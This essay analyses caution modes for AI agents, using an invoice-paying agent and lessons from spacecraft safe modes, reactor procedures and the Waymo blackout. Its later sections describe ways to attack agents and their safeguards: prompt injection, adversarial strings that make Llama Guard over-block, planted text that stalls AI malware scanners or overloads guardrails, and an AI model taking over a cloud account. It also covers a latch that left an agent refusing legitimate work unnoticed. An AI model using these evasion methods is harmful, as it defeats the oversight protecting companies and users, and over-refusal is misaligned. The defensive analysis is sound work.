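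To compare exit rules, the researchers gave the agent a warning of strength 0.8, then one, two or four quiet rounds, then a risky task. LoopHarness would block the task if the score was still at least 0.5. The decaying score kept 70 percent of its value each round. Each cell below shows the share of 200 attacks that succeeded.

| Quiet rounds | Score resets each round | Score decays | Score latches |
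|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% (score 0.560) | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% (score 0.392) | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% (score 0.193) | 0% |

With decay, one extra quiet round made the difference between blocking every attack and blocking none. The formula predicts this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software follows the formula. The experiment doesn't measure how often real attackers wait.

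In a broader test with five kinds of attack and 1,000 attacked runs, 0.1 percent of attacks succeeded against the full LoopHarness. Between 88.4 and 97.6 percent succeeded against the baselines, which ranged from no defence to safeguards within each job and simpler kinds of review. In matching runs without an attack, LoopHarness completed 96.9 percent of the target tasks, while an agent with no defence completed 97.4 percent.

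However, the design of the comparison favours LoopHarness, because each kind of attack broke a rule that a specific part of LoopHarness was meant to enforce. Some test tasks also came from the set used for tuning. The gap was much smaller on other attacks, which left evidence within a single job and used tasks kept out of the tuning. The ordinary safeguards let through at most 6.2 percent of these attacks, and LoopHarness let through none. Wu and colleagues also used only one combination of models and one random seed.

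LoopHarness provides no way to clear the latch, which is a serious weakness. In a test where the only aim was to set the latch, the agent never finished all its tasks, whereas the agent with ordinary safeguards always did. A forced halt alerts the operator, but LoopHarness recorded none in those runs. A company's agent could therefore refuse legitimate work for days without anyone knowing why.

A company can also limit damage with a budget. LoopHarness counts irreversible actions that break its authorisation rules or come with evidence of an attack, and stops the agent when the count reaches B. Waiting doesn't reduce the count. Let m be the most irreversible actions possible in a round, and δ the minimum chance that a checker catches a round containing an unauthorised action that the rules allow. The average number of unauthorised actions is then at most

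$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta}$$

If B is 2, m is 1 and δ is 0.5, the limit is four, however long the job lasts. The proof doesn't depend on the latch, which is meant to keep an attacker from getting repeated opportunities. But four wrong payments of €18,400 would still cost €73,600, and the researchers' tests don't show that δ stays above any particular value.

### How long an unexplained anomaly should matter

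LoopHarness gives little lasting weight to the signals that a diffuse caution mode relies on. If an action could do a lot of harm, or the checker can't determine whether it is safe, LoopHarness may send the current job for closer review, but neither signal affects the next round. Other evidence of an attack carries over but fades, and only a broken rule sets the latch. Wu and colleagues chose this arrangement because ordinary work would otherwise degrade later rounds. For example, deleting a record with proper approval is high-impact but isn't a sign of an attack, so an agent shouldn't lose permissions for doing it.

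Two account numbers for one supplier don't break any of these rules. LoopHarness might send today's invoice for review and then start the next one with no memory of the conflict, even though the next account number comes from the same register. Latching on every oddity would be worse. If 1 percent of normal tasks set off a false alarm, the agent would have a 37 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without latching, and a 0.7 percent chance of completing 500.

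This is a strong argument against long-lasting caution, but a short period can still be justified. If someone has tampered with the register, the next few payments are riskier than usual, whether or not anyone can name the cause. Suppose an alarm leaves a 0.9 percent chance of tampering, each clean check multiplies the odds by 0.82, and further payments are also about €18,400. With the costs used earlier, the full mode (€20 per payment, preventing 80 percent of the loss) is best until there have been five consecutive clean checks. The mild mode (€1 per payment, preventing 50 percent) is then best until the 22nd, after which normal operation is cheaper.

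This schedule won't stop a thief who can wait for 22 clean checks. The company can reduce that risk by holding the suspicious €18,400 payment until a clerk has checked the account, however many clean checks follow, while letting the extra caution about other suppliers fade. LoopHarness has a similar gap, because evidence that doesn't involve a broken rule decays there too.

### Clearing one action at a time

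Wu and colleagues recommend requiring an explicit, authenticated approval with a limited scope to clear a latch. LoopHarness already has a similar rule for rejected work, which can return only with an approval issued after the rejection. One signed record must cover both the action and its destination. In the invoice agent's case, nobody could release today's payment by using last month's permission to pay the supplier, or by combining permission to pay the supplier with a separate record that mentions account 4471.

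Restrictions that only tighten are a known problem in systems that track what an agent has read. An agent that opens one unvetted email in the morning may be unable to make legitimate payments all afternoon. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that when such a restriction blocks an action because its data is too untrusted or its recipient isn't allowed, the agent can't clear the block by reading more. Their system lets a person or an approved program authorise one exact action while leaving the general restriction in place. For example, a clerk could release €18,400 to the account ending in 0926 without unblocking any other payment.

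The system can also prevent the main agent from becoming restricted. A temporary copy of the agent reads the email and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "new account" or "no change". An attacker who controls the copy can still make it choose the wrong answer, so the company shouldn't treat the answer as verified. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs, and task success ranged from 64.2 to 91 percent.

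Earlier refusals in a conversation may also keep an agent cautious after the software has restored its permissions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that refusing a large request made some models less likely to grant a smaller version and others more likely. Starting a new session after clearance would remove that influence, but the agent would need a summary of any unfinished work.

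Even when each clearance is narrow, the company needs enough staff to review the holds. If 48 alarms a day each put one supplier on hold, and clerks take an average of two working days to clear them, about 96 holds will be in force at any time. The company could require a clerk's clearance only for holds triggered by broken rules or large suspicious payments, and let milder restrictions expire on their own.

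### Checking that the system is ready

An alarm can end before the system is ready to resume work. TESS, a NASA space telescope that looks for planets around other stars, entered safe mode on 8 April 2024 during scheduled engineering work. According to NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026), by 17 April all its instruments were back on and it was making new observations.

On 23 April, TESS went back into safe mode after failing to unload momentum from its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that control where it points. This routine job depends on the propulsion system, which operators had not successfully repressurised after the first safe mode. They corrected this, and TESS resumed observations on 3 May. The telescope had been able to observe between the two safe modes, so working instruments were not enough to show that the recovery was complete.

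NASA was still investigating the cause of the first safe mode on 7 May, four days after TESS had returned to work for the second time. Operators can therefore end a caution mode without a full diagnosis. But they need a checklist of everything that the mode, or the work done during it, may have changed. For the invoice agent, it could include these steps:

- Confirm the supplier's account through a source outside the register.
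- Record any payments that clerks made by hand, so that the agent doesn't make them again.
- Compare every waiting payment with the current records and renew approvals that have expired.
- Test each credential and connection that the mode switched off, including those the agent uses only at the end of the month.
- Reset the detector's running total if the clerk has explained the conflicts, because the old total could set off another alarm at once.

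A clerk should sign off the list, because an agent that is confused about the register may also be wrong about whether it has recovered. The company can then restore permissions in stages. On the first day, the agent might send only payments below €500, including one test of each kind of payment it normally makes. If a credential no longer works, staff will find out from a small test payment instead of a missed tax deadline.

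## What spacecraft, reactors and robotaxis show about running such a mode

TESS is one of many machines that already have a caution mode. Spacecraft records show how often such a mode comes on and how long people take to end it. Nuclear plants have the longest experience of acting before a diagnosis, and a power cut in San Francisco showed what happens when a whole fleet of robotaxis sends requests for help at once.

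### What a spacecraft keeps running

In safe mode, a spacecraft suspends its mission and does only what it needs to survive. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual response of craft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The craft cancels its current list of commands, switches off nonessential equipment and turns to an angle that keeps it from overheating or freezing. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but doesn't need exact pointing. These steps keep the craft powered, at a tolerable temperature and in radio contact, which gives engineers on Earth time to work out what went wrong.

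The mode is a last resort. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter enters safe mode when it detects a condition for which it has no more specific response, according to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*. Some faults need a specific response because engineers on Earth couldn't act in time. Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close after a fuel tank has been pressurised. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, the tank could have reached a catastrophic pressure before the first reading arrived on Earth, more than an hour later.

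A spacecraft also needs a plan for when nobody answers. Cassini had a timer that restarted whenever a command arrived, and it usually allowed several days of silence. If the timer ran out, the craft treated the silence as a receiver failure. It entered safe mode, waited 15 hours for a command, then tried different combinations of radio equipment, five to seven hours apart. It would have repeated this cycle until a command got through.

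Many spacecraft respond only after several bad readings in a row, so that they don't react to every stray one. If one reading in 100 is false and the errors are independent, the chance that three in a row are all false is one in a million. Repeating the lookup wouldn't help the invoice agent much, because a register with a wrong account number will return it every time.

### How often safe mode happens

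Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary craft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. They modelled the time T until the next event with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in reliability engineering:

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\theta)^\beta}$$

The best fit had θ at 228 days and β at 0.87, which gives an average of 245 days between events and an 80 percent chance that the next one comes within 400 days. Because β is below 1, the risk is highest at the start of each interval and then declines. Under the fitted curve, the chance of another event within 30 days is 16 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under a constant risk with the same average. This is weak support for extra care just after a return to normal operation. Part of the effect may come from new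 spacecraft, because the first interval begins at launch.

Recovery took 56 hours on average, and between 72 and 75 percent of recoveries finished within 72 hours. In the best-fitting model, about one recovery in 20 belonged to a separate group that took around nine days. A company that plans its staffing around the average would be unprepared for these longer recoveries.

On these averages, a craft spends about 1 percent of its time recovering. The total time lost is higher because engineers first have to notice the problem. For a proposed Mars orbiter, Pujari and colleagues assumed one radio contact every three days, so an event would go unnoticed for a day and a half on average. They added 12 hours for restarting normal work. In an earlier version of the simulation, described in Pujari's *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2018),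 95 percent of missions lost no more than about 2.9 percent of their time.

Pujari could use only about 180 of the intervals and 120 of the recovery times, and the recorded recovery times are usually overestimates. The analysis also assumes that no craft enters safe mode again while still recovering. Every craft in the database had a safe mode, so the data can't show how many would have been lost without one.

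The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and "unknown". The intervals before events of unknown cause fell into two clusters, one of up to about 100 days and one stretching to about 700. Pujari suggests the "unknown" label may cover two kinds of problem, but doesn't identify them. Some events may be "unknown" only because the records are incomplete.

In February 2009, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted and entered safe mode, possibly because a cosmic ray had produced a false voltage reading lasting nine microseconds. Engineers planned to restore normal operation within days, before they had confirmed the cause. By late August the orbiter had entered safe mode for the fourth time that year, and engineers were still looking for a root cause of the earlier events, according to JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again*. This time they kept it in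 safe mode until December while they prepared new software, because they had found that two badly timed reboots might end the mission. A company could likewise clear an AI agent quickly after the first unexplained alarm and hold it much longer after several similar ones.

### What safe mode costs

Juno, which orbits Jupiter, entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025. According to NASA, it did so about an hour before its closest approach to the planet and again 45 minutes after. Each time, the craft rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna towards Earth. Early signs suggested that radiation near Jupiter caused both entries. Safe mode couldn't remove the radiation, which may be why the craft entered it again so soon. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, and the next close approach was more than a month away. These were only the third and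 fourth entries since Juno arrived in 2016, and it recovered fully from all four.

A short stop can also cause a long delay. The Dawn probe was on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres when it entered safe mode on 11 September 2014. Five days later, JPL's *Dawn Operating Normally After Safe Mode Triggered* (2014) reported that it was thrusting normally again. *Optimizing Low-Thrust Trajectories for Multiple Missed Thrust Events* (Laipert, 2025) reports that four days without thrust delayed Dawn's first science orbit by 26 days. Dawn's ion engine pushed very gently and had to run for much of the journey, so engineers had to redesign the approach after the outage. On a faster approach, an outage at the wrong moment could end a mission.

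Laipert estimates that a one-year flight with such an engine has roughly a 50 percent chance of more than one outage. Mission planners can schedule perhaps 60 to 90 days without thrust before arrival and shorten that period if they lose time earlier, but the craft can then deliver less mass. The invoice agent can get the same kind of slack while giving up less, by checking its records well before a payment is due.

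Some events can't be postponed, such as the engine burn that puts a craft into orbit. Morgan explains that during these events the fault response must put finishing the job ahead of the craft's safety. Missing a repeatable event matters much less. When Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010, engineers didn't expect it to be fully working for a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan nine days later, but JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* noted that 53 more Titan flybys were planned.

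Safe mode can even destroy the craft. NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, and its review board published a likely explanation the following year. After a problem with a solar panel, the orbiter turned to an angle that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and within about 12 hours both batteries had run down. The programmed safety response did not check whether the new angle was thermally safe. An earlier command error had also left the antenna pointing the wrong way, so the orbiter couldn't report the problem.

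### Reactors after Three Mile Island

A reactor crew can't switch everything off and wait for an expert. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, at about 6 percent of full power at first and still more than 1 percent an hour later. So the crew has to keep the fuel under water even if they don't know what has gone wrong.

Before 1979, American nuclear plants had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident. The crew had to diagnose the accident, for example as a coolant leak or a broken steam pipe, before they could choose a procedure. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the crew misdiagnosed the accident. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. An indicator light went out when the valve received a signal to close, and the crew took this to mean that it had closed. They also expected a leak to lower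 the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. Because the level was rising instead, they decided that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The crew didn't need to find the valve to respond correctly. The pressure and temperature readings together showed that water in the reactor was starting to boil, so the reactor needed more water whatever the cause.

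The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew this lesson in its requirements. In NUREG-0737, its 1980 list of changes after the accident, it told plants to analyse accidents with several failures at once and to improve their procedures accordingly. A supplement in December 1982 called for procedures organised around safety functions, so that operators could handle a wide range of events, including their own mistakes, without having to diagnose them. The version for Westinghouse reactors has six functions, in this order of priority:

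| Safety function | What the crew needs to confirm |
|---|---|
| Subcriticality | The chain reaction has stopped and isn't restarting |
| Core cooling | The water leaving the core isn't too hot |
| Heat sink | The steam generators can carry heat away |
| Vessel integrity | The reactor vessel isn't cooling too fast under pressure |
| Containment | Pressure in the surrounding building is under control |
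| Inventory | The reactor system holds the right amount of water |

For each function, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings leads to a colour. Green means the function is satisfied, while yellow, orange and red mark increasingly serious problems. If the water leaving the core is hotter than about 650°C, core cooling is red. The crew then leaves whatever procedure it is following and works on core cooling, unless subcriticality is red too.

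These procedures still include diagnosis. After an emergency shutdown, the crew works through questions that may identify a particular accident, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, and then follows the procedure for it. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking the six functions in case the diagnosis is wrong. The crew may reduce emergency cooling only after several readings agree, including one showing that the coolant is safely below its boiling point, so a high water level alone is no longer enough.

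The evidence on how well the procedures work is mixed. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, but plants also improved their training, simulators and control rooms after that year's accident, so the record can't be attributed to the procedures alone. In a 1994 study for the NRC, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis watched crews from two plants handle 38 simulated emergencies that were designed to be hard to understand. In a number of cases, the crews coped because they worked out for themselves what was happening and dealt with problems the procedures didn't fully cover. Symptoms were a good basis for the first response, but crews still needed to understand the cause.

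The NRC's investigation of a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed that a clear rule may also not be enough to make a crew act when following it means a long and costly clean-up. On 9 June, the plant lost all the water supply to its steam generators for about 12 minutes. Its symptom-based procedure called for a backup method that cools the core by releasing radioactive water into the containment building. The shift supervisor held off, expecting the normal supply to return soon. It did, and the core was unharmed.

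This is the closest precedent for acting before a diagnosis, although it differs from a single caution mode. A reactor crew responds to low water and to high building pressure in different ways. An invoice agent could use the same idea by checking a few functions instead of looking for particular attacks:

- Has someone confirmed the destination of every waiting payment through a source outside the register?
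- Can staff still cancel the payments that the agent has scheduled?
- Do the records show which payments have already gone out?
- Will urgent payments go out on time?

If the answer to the first question is no, the agent holds the unconfirmed payments. If only the last answer is no, it alerts a clerk and carries on. In either case, the agent doesn't need a theory about the two account numbers.

### The San Francisco blackout

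On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request that a remote worker confirm its assessment of the situation. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

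This time a spike in requests created a backlog for the staff, Waymo said three days later, although its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Some cars stood still while they waited for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in stages. It resumed service the next day.

The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. Waymo didn't report how many crossings had needed confirmation or how many cars had waited too long, so the failure rate is unclear. Its main change was to give every car information about power cuts, in effect replacing part of a general caution mode with a response to a known cause. Cars could then proceed through dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans and its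 work with first responders.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. California's Public Utilities Commission looked into the incident, and its Department of Motor Vehicles said it was discussing emergency responses with Waymo and drafting rules for remote drivers. A state law passed in 2024, with duties that start in July 2026, lets emergency officials send robotaxi companies a message marking an area to avoid. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. One instruction can reach a whole fleet, but it won't free a car stuck waiting for a remote worker.

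### Staffing for alarms that arrive together

Common-cause alarms occur when one shared event makes many agents raise an alarm at once. They can overwhelm a review team that is large enough on an ordinary day. If n agents each raise c checks an hour and each check takes m minutes, the number of reviewers they keep busy is

$$R = \frac{n\,c\,m}{60}$$

If 1,000 agents each need one two-minute check an hour, R, the hours of checking needed per hour, is about 33. If a shared event multiplies the number of checks by ten, R rises to about 333.

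On an ordinary day, 33 reviewers would fall slightly behind. With 34, each would be busy 98 percent of the time, and the average wait would be about two and a half minutes by a standard queueing formula, if checks arrive at random. With 40, the average wait would fall to a few seconds. A few extra reviewers would therefore shorten ordinary waits a lot, but they couldn't absorb a tenfold surge.

Suppose the company has 40 reviewers, who can together answer 1,200 checks an hour, and that an agent stops while it waits. During the surge, each working agent needs a new check every six minutes, so the reviewers can keep only about 120 agents working at a time. The other 880 are stopped, and each stop lasts about 44 minutes. When the event is over, the queue takes another hour and a half to clear. The stopped agents may be able to continue, as most of Waymo's cars apparently were.

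Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If each request took two minutes, the assistants could answer 2,100 an hour, or fewer than one per car an hour. Many requests probably take less time.

Employing 333 reviewers in case of a surge would be wasteful, since about 300 of them would have nothing to do on most days. The alternative is to make sure most checks in a surge don't need a separate answer. At 10,000 checks an hour, 40 reviewers can handle 12 percent, so the software would have to settle at least 88 percent another way.

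Grouping the checks by cause is the most promising way to reduce the work. Suppose a company moves its supplier register to new software overnight, and by 9:00 the invoice agent has found 1,200 conflicts because the new system stores account numbers in a different format. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one clerk 25 working days. But the clerk could examine 20 of them, see that only the format differs, and write a rule that releases payments whose account numbers are otherwise identical. If 1,197 fit the rule, the clerk has three left to investigate. The rule has to be exact, because approving a careless one could release hundreds of wrong payments.

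The company should also decide what an agent does when no one answers. A car can pull over at a safe spot, and an invoice agent can move on to other suppliers. Reviewers should see the most urgent cases first, so agents have to send a deadline with each request. A long queue also adds to alarm fatigue. To test this, the company could trigger several hundred alarms at once in a drill and measure how long the last agent waits.

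The shared event may also disable the reviewers. A power cut can shut down their office or the phone line they would use to call a supplier. At Fukushima, the 2011 tsunami cut the power to several reactors at once and left crews without many of the instruments that symptom-based procedures depend on. Three of the reactors melted down. A review team in another city, with its own way of reaching suppliers, would be less exposed to such an event.

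### Which of these AI agents resemble

The three settings differ in ways that determine how far a company can copy them.

| | Is there a stable safe state? | Can the system wait? | Who diagnoses? | Do failures coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interplanetary spacecraft | Usually | Often for days, except during critical events | Engineers on Earth | Rarely |
| Nuclear reactor | Only with continued cooling | No, cooling can't wait | The crew, while keeping the core cool | Sometimes, through shared power or a natural disaster |
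| Robotaxi | Depends on where it stops | Briefly, in traffic | Software and remote staff | Often, because cars share roads, maps and software |
| Invoice agent | Yes, if no payment is half finished | Usually for hours | A clerk | Often, because agents share models and tools |

An invoice agent can stop as safely as a spacecraft, and usually long enough for a clerk to investigate. But its alarms can't get the same attention, because it raises about 1,000 a month and one clerk deals with them all. A typical interplanetary craft enters safe mode about one and a half times a year and has a team of engineers who know it well.

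The agent's staffing needs are much closer to a robotaxi's. Thousands of agents may run on the same model and query the same database, so an update to either can set off all their alarms in the same minute. Spacecraft designers can mostly ignore this problem. Morgan writes that their fault protection assumes one fault at a time and treats any further alarms during the response as symptoms of the first. Spacecraft fault protection also isn't generally required to guard against sabotage, but a company that handles payments needs that protection.

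An agent that can't safely stop, such as one balancing a power grid, is more like a reactor. Its designers need to decide which functions must continue during an alarm and who can take them over. Coding agents are usually easier to stop, unless they are halfway through moving a live database. The same agent can therefore fall in different rows of the table for different tasks, and its caution mode should depend on what it is doing when the alarm goes off.

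## Attackers who avoid the alarm or set it off on purpose

Attackers can adapt to an alarm, unlike bugs and power cuts. A thief who knows that the invoice agent counts conflicts between records will try to avoid causing any. A saboteur who only wants to harm the company will try to cause as many as possible, because each one can raise a false alarm and hold up a payment.

### Harmful cases that look normal

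No detector can separate cases that look the same to it. Let s stand for everything the detector measures, and A(s) for the chance that it raises an alarm after measuring s. The share of threats it catches, t, and the share of normal tasks that set it off, f, are

$$t = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{threat})\,A(s), \qquad f = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{normal})\,A(s)$$

If threats produce each measurement exactly as often as normal tasks do, the two sums are equal, so t = f at any threshold. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this result for LoopHarness. When the measurements differ a little, t can exceed f by at most

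$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \big|P(s \mid \text{threat}) - P(s \mid \text{normal})\big|$$

With d at 0.05 and false alarms on 1 percent of normal tasks, the detector catches at most 6 percent of threats.

When t = f, an alarm carries no information, so the company is no better off than it would be without a detector. The full caution mode is then worth using only on payments above €250,000.

Because the thief changed the supplier register a week earlier, the fraudulent invoice produces no conflicts. Honest invoices sometimes do, so the detector would flag the thief less often than it flags honest suppliers.

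To fix this, the company needs new information, such as the bank's own list of past payments, which would show that the company has never paid the account ending in 4471. Changing the threshold or analyzing the same measurements more cleverly won't help. Checking the bank's list would also produce some errors, because honest suppliers change banks too.

### Why manipulated inputs are hard to detect

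Detection can be difficult even when a difference exists. Most of the theory concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors that relied on supposed differences between altered and natural inputs. Those differences were not intrinsic to altered inputs, and many of the defences failed even against attackers who didn't know about them.

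It seems easier to notice that something is wrong with an input than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is small. Suppose a detector withstands any change of up to size ε, meaning that it either rejects the altered input or still labels it correctly. Anyone can then build a classifier that labels inputs correctly after any change of up to ε/2:

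1. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original input lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Anything else the search finds is within ε of the original, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance. Error-correcting codes can similarly detect more errors than they can correct. For example, if any two valid supplier codes differ in at least three digits, software can detect two wrong digits but correct only one.

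The search would take far too long in practice, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector. But researchers can use it to check ambitious claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Later tests broke many such detectors completely. The theorem covers only small changes to an input, while a thief can forge a whole invoice.

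*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, screening a language model's prompts and answers for harmful content can require an infeasible amount of computation. The text may contain the difference between a harmful prompt and a harmless one, much as an encrypted message contains its meaning, without any practical filter being able to find it. This result doesn't show that ordinary fraud is such a case.

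Detectors that read a model's internal computation aren't immune either, since researchers have evaded them in experiments.

### False alarms on purpose

The best-documented deliberate false alarms involve robotaxis. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. The cars treated a cone as a sign of emergency and stopped, according to Mission Local (2023). KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the group stopped dozens of cars in two weeks. Each car stayed shut down until someone removed the cone or a technician reset the system, according to Dealerfloor, which cites local coverage.

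*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that Denver police link one man to about 30 incidents since Waymo launched there in September 2026. The man blocks the cars, traps them with cones and throws eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000, and that prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage. The cost per incident is about $70 if Waymo's figure covers all 30, or about $290 if it covers only the seven in October.

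Most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Fortune (2023) reports that San Francisco's fire department logged 66 incidents with robotaxis between May 2022 and July 2023, and that the department's chief described cars blocking fire engines. Cones didn't cause those incidents, but a car stopped by a cone can also block a street. Passengers may be at risk too. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger.

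An attacker may not have to touch a self-driving car to make it overly cautious. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) tested three open-source driving planners for excessive caution and found nine flaws that an attacker could exploit with harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road.

Language-model safeguards have the same weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether adding short, seemingly harmless strings to ordinary requests would make safeguards block them. With full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, they could make it block over 97 percent of requests by adding about 30 characters. Llama Guard 3 was also more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard, which suggests that developers had worked more on misses than on false alarms. Against GPT-4o, whose parameters they couldn't see, they succeeded at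 most 15.5 percent of the time. The attacker in this experiment must first get into the user's prompt template. The invoice agent is easier to reach because anyone can send it an invoice.

Defenders have used the same weakness against attackers. Tracebit, a security company, hid text in decoy credentials to trigger the safeguards of AI agents that were breaking into a cloud account. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that, across 152 runs with five models, complete takeovers fell from 36 percent of runs without the text to 1 percent with it. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93 percent of runs without the text and in none with it. Tracebit was testing its own product, but if a short text can stop an attacking agent, a similar text in a supplier's file might well stop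 an agent doing legitimate work.

### When a false alarm helps the thief

Attackers can also set off a false alarm deliberately to evade detection. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group had planted text on a forbidden subject in the script, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. Such tricks are unreliable. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis, and even the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in only about 35 percent of test runs.

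The harm depends on how the company's software handles an unfinished scan. If it treats the scan as a pass, the attacker gets in, but if it quarantines the file, the planted text has only drawn attention to the file.

Attackers can also overload an agent's guardrail, the language model that checks its actions. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), text planted in web pages and documents made guardrails take up to 148 times as long. One document could slow down other agents that shared the same guardrail. Some systems let actions through when the guardrail runs out of resources, so attackers could use the delay to get past it.

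Attackers can also use up the time of the people who check alarms. The invoice agent's 48 alarms a day already fill one clerk's working day, so a saboteur who causes another 48 leaves half of all alarms unchecked each evening. If the company holds the unchecked payments, honest suppliers wait longer every day. If it releases them, a theft that set off the alarm has about an even chance of going through. The planted alarms also halve the share of alarms that are real, from 0.9 to 0.45 percent, which raises the smallest payment that justifies the full mode from about €2,800 to €5,600.

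### One threshold for two kinds of attacker

Lowering the alarm threshold makes it harder for a thief to go undetected but easier for a saboteur to set off the alarm on purpose. Suppose the invoice agent makes five independent record checks per invoice and, as in the earlier example, 2 percent of checks on honest invoices produce a conflict.

| Conflicts needed for an alarm | Conflicts a thief can cause unnoticed | Conflicts a saboteur must cause | False alarms on 100,000 honest invoices |
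|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | about 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | about 380 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | about 9,600 |

If the threshold is one, a single email claiming that a supplier has changed banks could hold up that supplier's payment, but raising the threshold to three might let the invoice with two conflicting account numbers go through unchecked.

Zhang and colleagues found this conflict when they tested two existing defences against their attack. Both reduced the number of requests the attack blocked, but they made the safeguards nearly useless. Even with no attack under way, the safeguards caught less than 30 percent of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10 percent of safe ones. Better defences may exist.

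### Remedies and their limits

Independent signals ease the conflict. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 percent of threats and raise false alarms on 1 percent of normal tasks, and their errors are independent. Responding when either one raises an alarm catches 99 percent of threats, with false alarms on about 2 percent of normal tasks. Requiring both catches 81 percent, with false alarms on 0.01 percent. The company can use both rules, so that one alarm triggers an extra check and two trigger a full hold. A saboteur then has to set off both detectors to cause serious disruption, and a thief has to get past both to avoid a check. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET makes a similar case for layered defenses in Markovic (2026), *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, adding that some non-AI layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex models.

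Finding independent signals is difficult. Johnston and colleagues found that many activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. One forged email might also affect two signals if staff copy its account number into both the register and the purchase order.

Confining caution to the affected task limits the disruption from each false alarm. A cone stops one car, and the saboteur needs another cone to stop the next. If the invoice agent holds only the payments to one supplier, the other 499 are unaffected. But the company is still poorly protected against a thief who has tampered with the whole register, because the agent will keep using it to pay the other suppliers. Confining caution also does little for a supplier the saboteur has targeted, since that supplier's payments are still held.

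Mild first steps, such as checking the disputed account against the bank's list, do little harm when the alarm is false. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) recommends that an AI system simply stop and notify the user, and criticises responses such as locking people out of their own systems. hadad also describes a safeguard that responds to an attack by switching to a weaker model that is more vulnerable to it, so a first step can look mild and still help the attacker. Even a sound first step will miss some thefts, and the company has to limit how long it runs, or an attacker could keep it occupied, as in *From Shield to Target*.

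The company can also limit how far one source can restrict the agent. An email from an unknown sender might trigger a hold on only the attached invoice, while a hold on all payments would need evidence from two systems that outsiders can't write to. If each source can hold up at most h payments, an attacker who controls k sources can hold up at most k × h. With h at 3, an attacker needs 100 sources to hold up 300 payments. But email addresses cost almost nothing, so the limit works only if the company counts verified suppliers instead of addresses. The rule also has a drawback. If one honest supplier correctly reports that the register is corrupt, the wider hold is delayed until someone confirms it.

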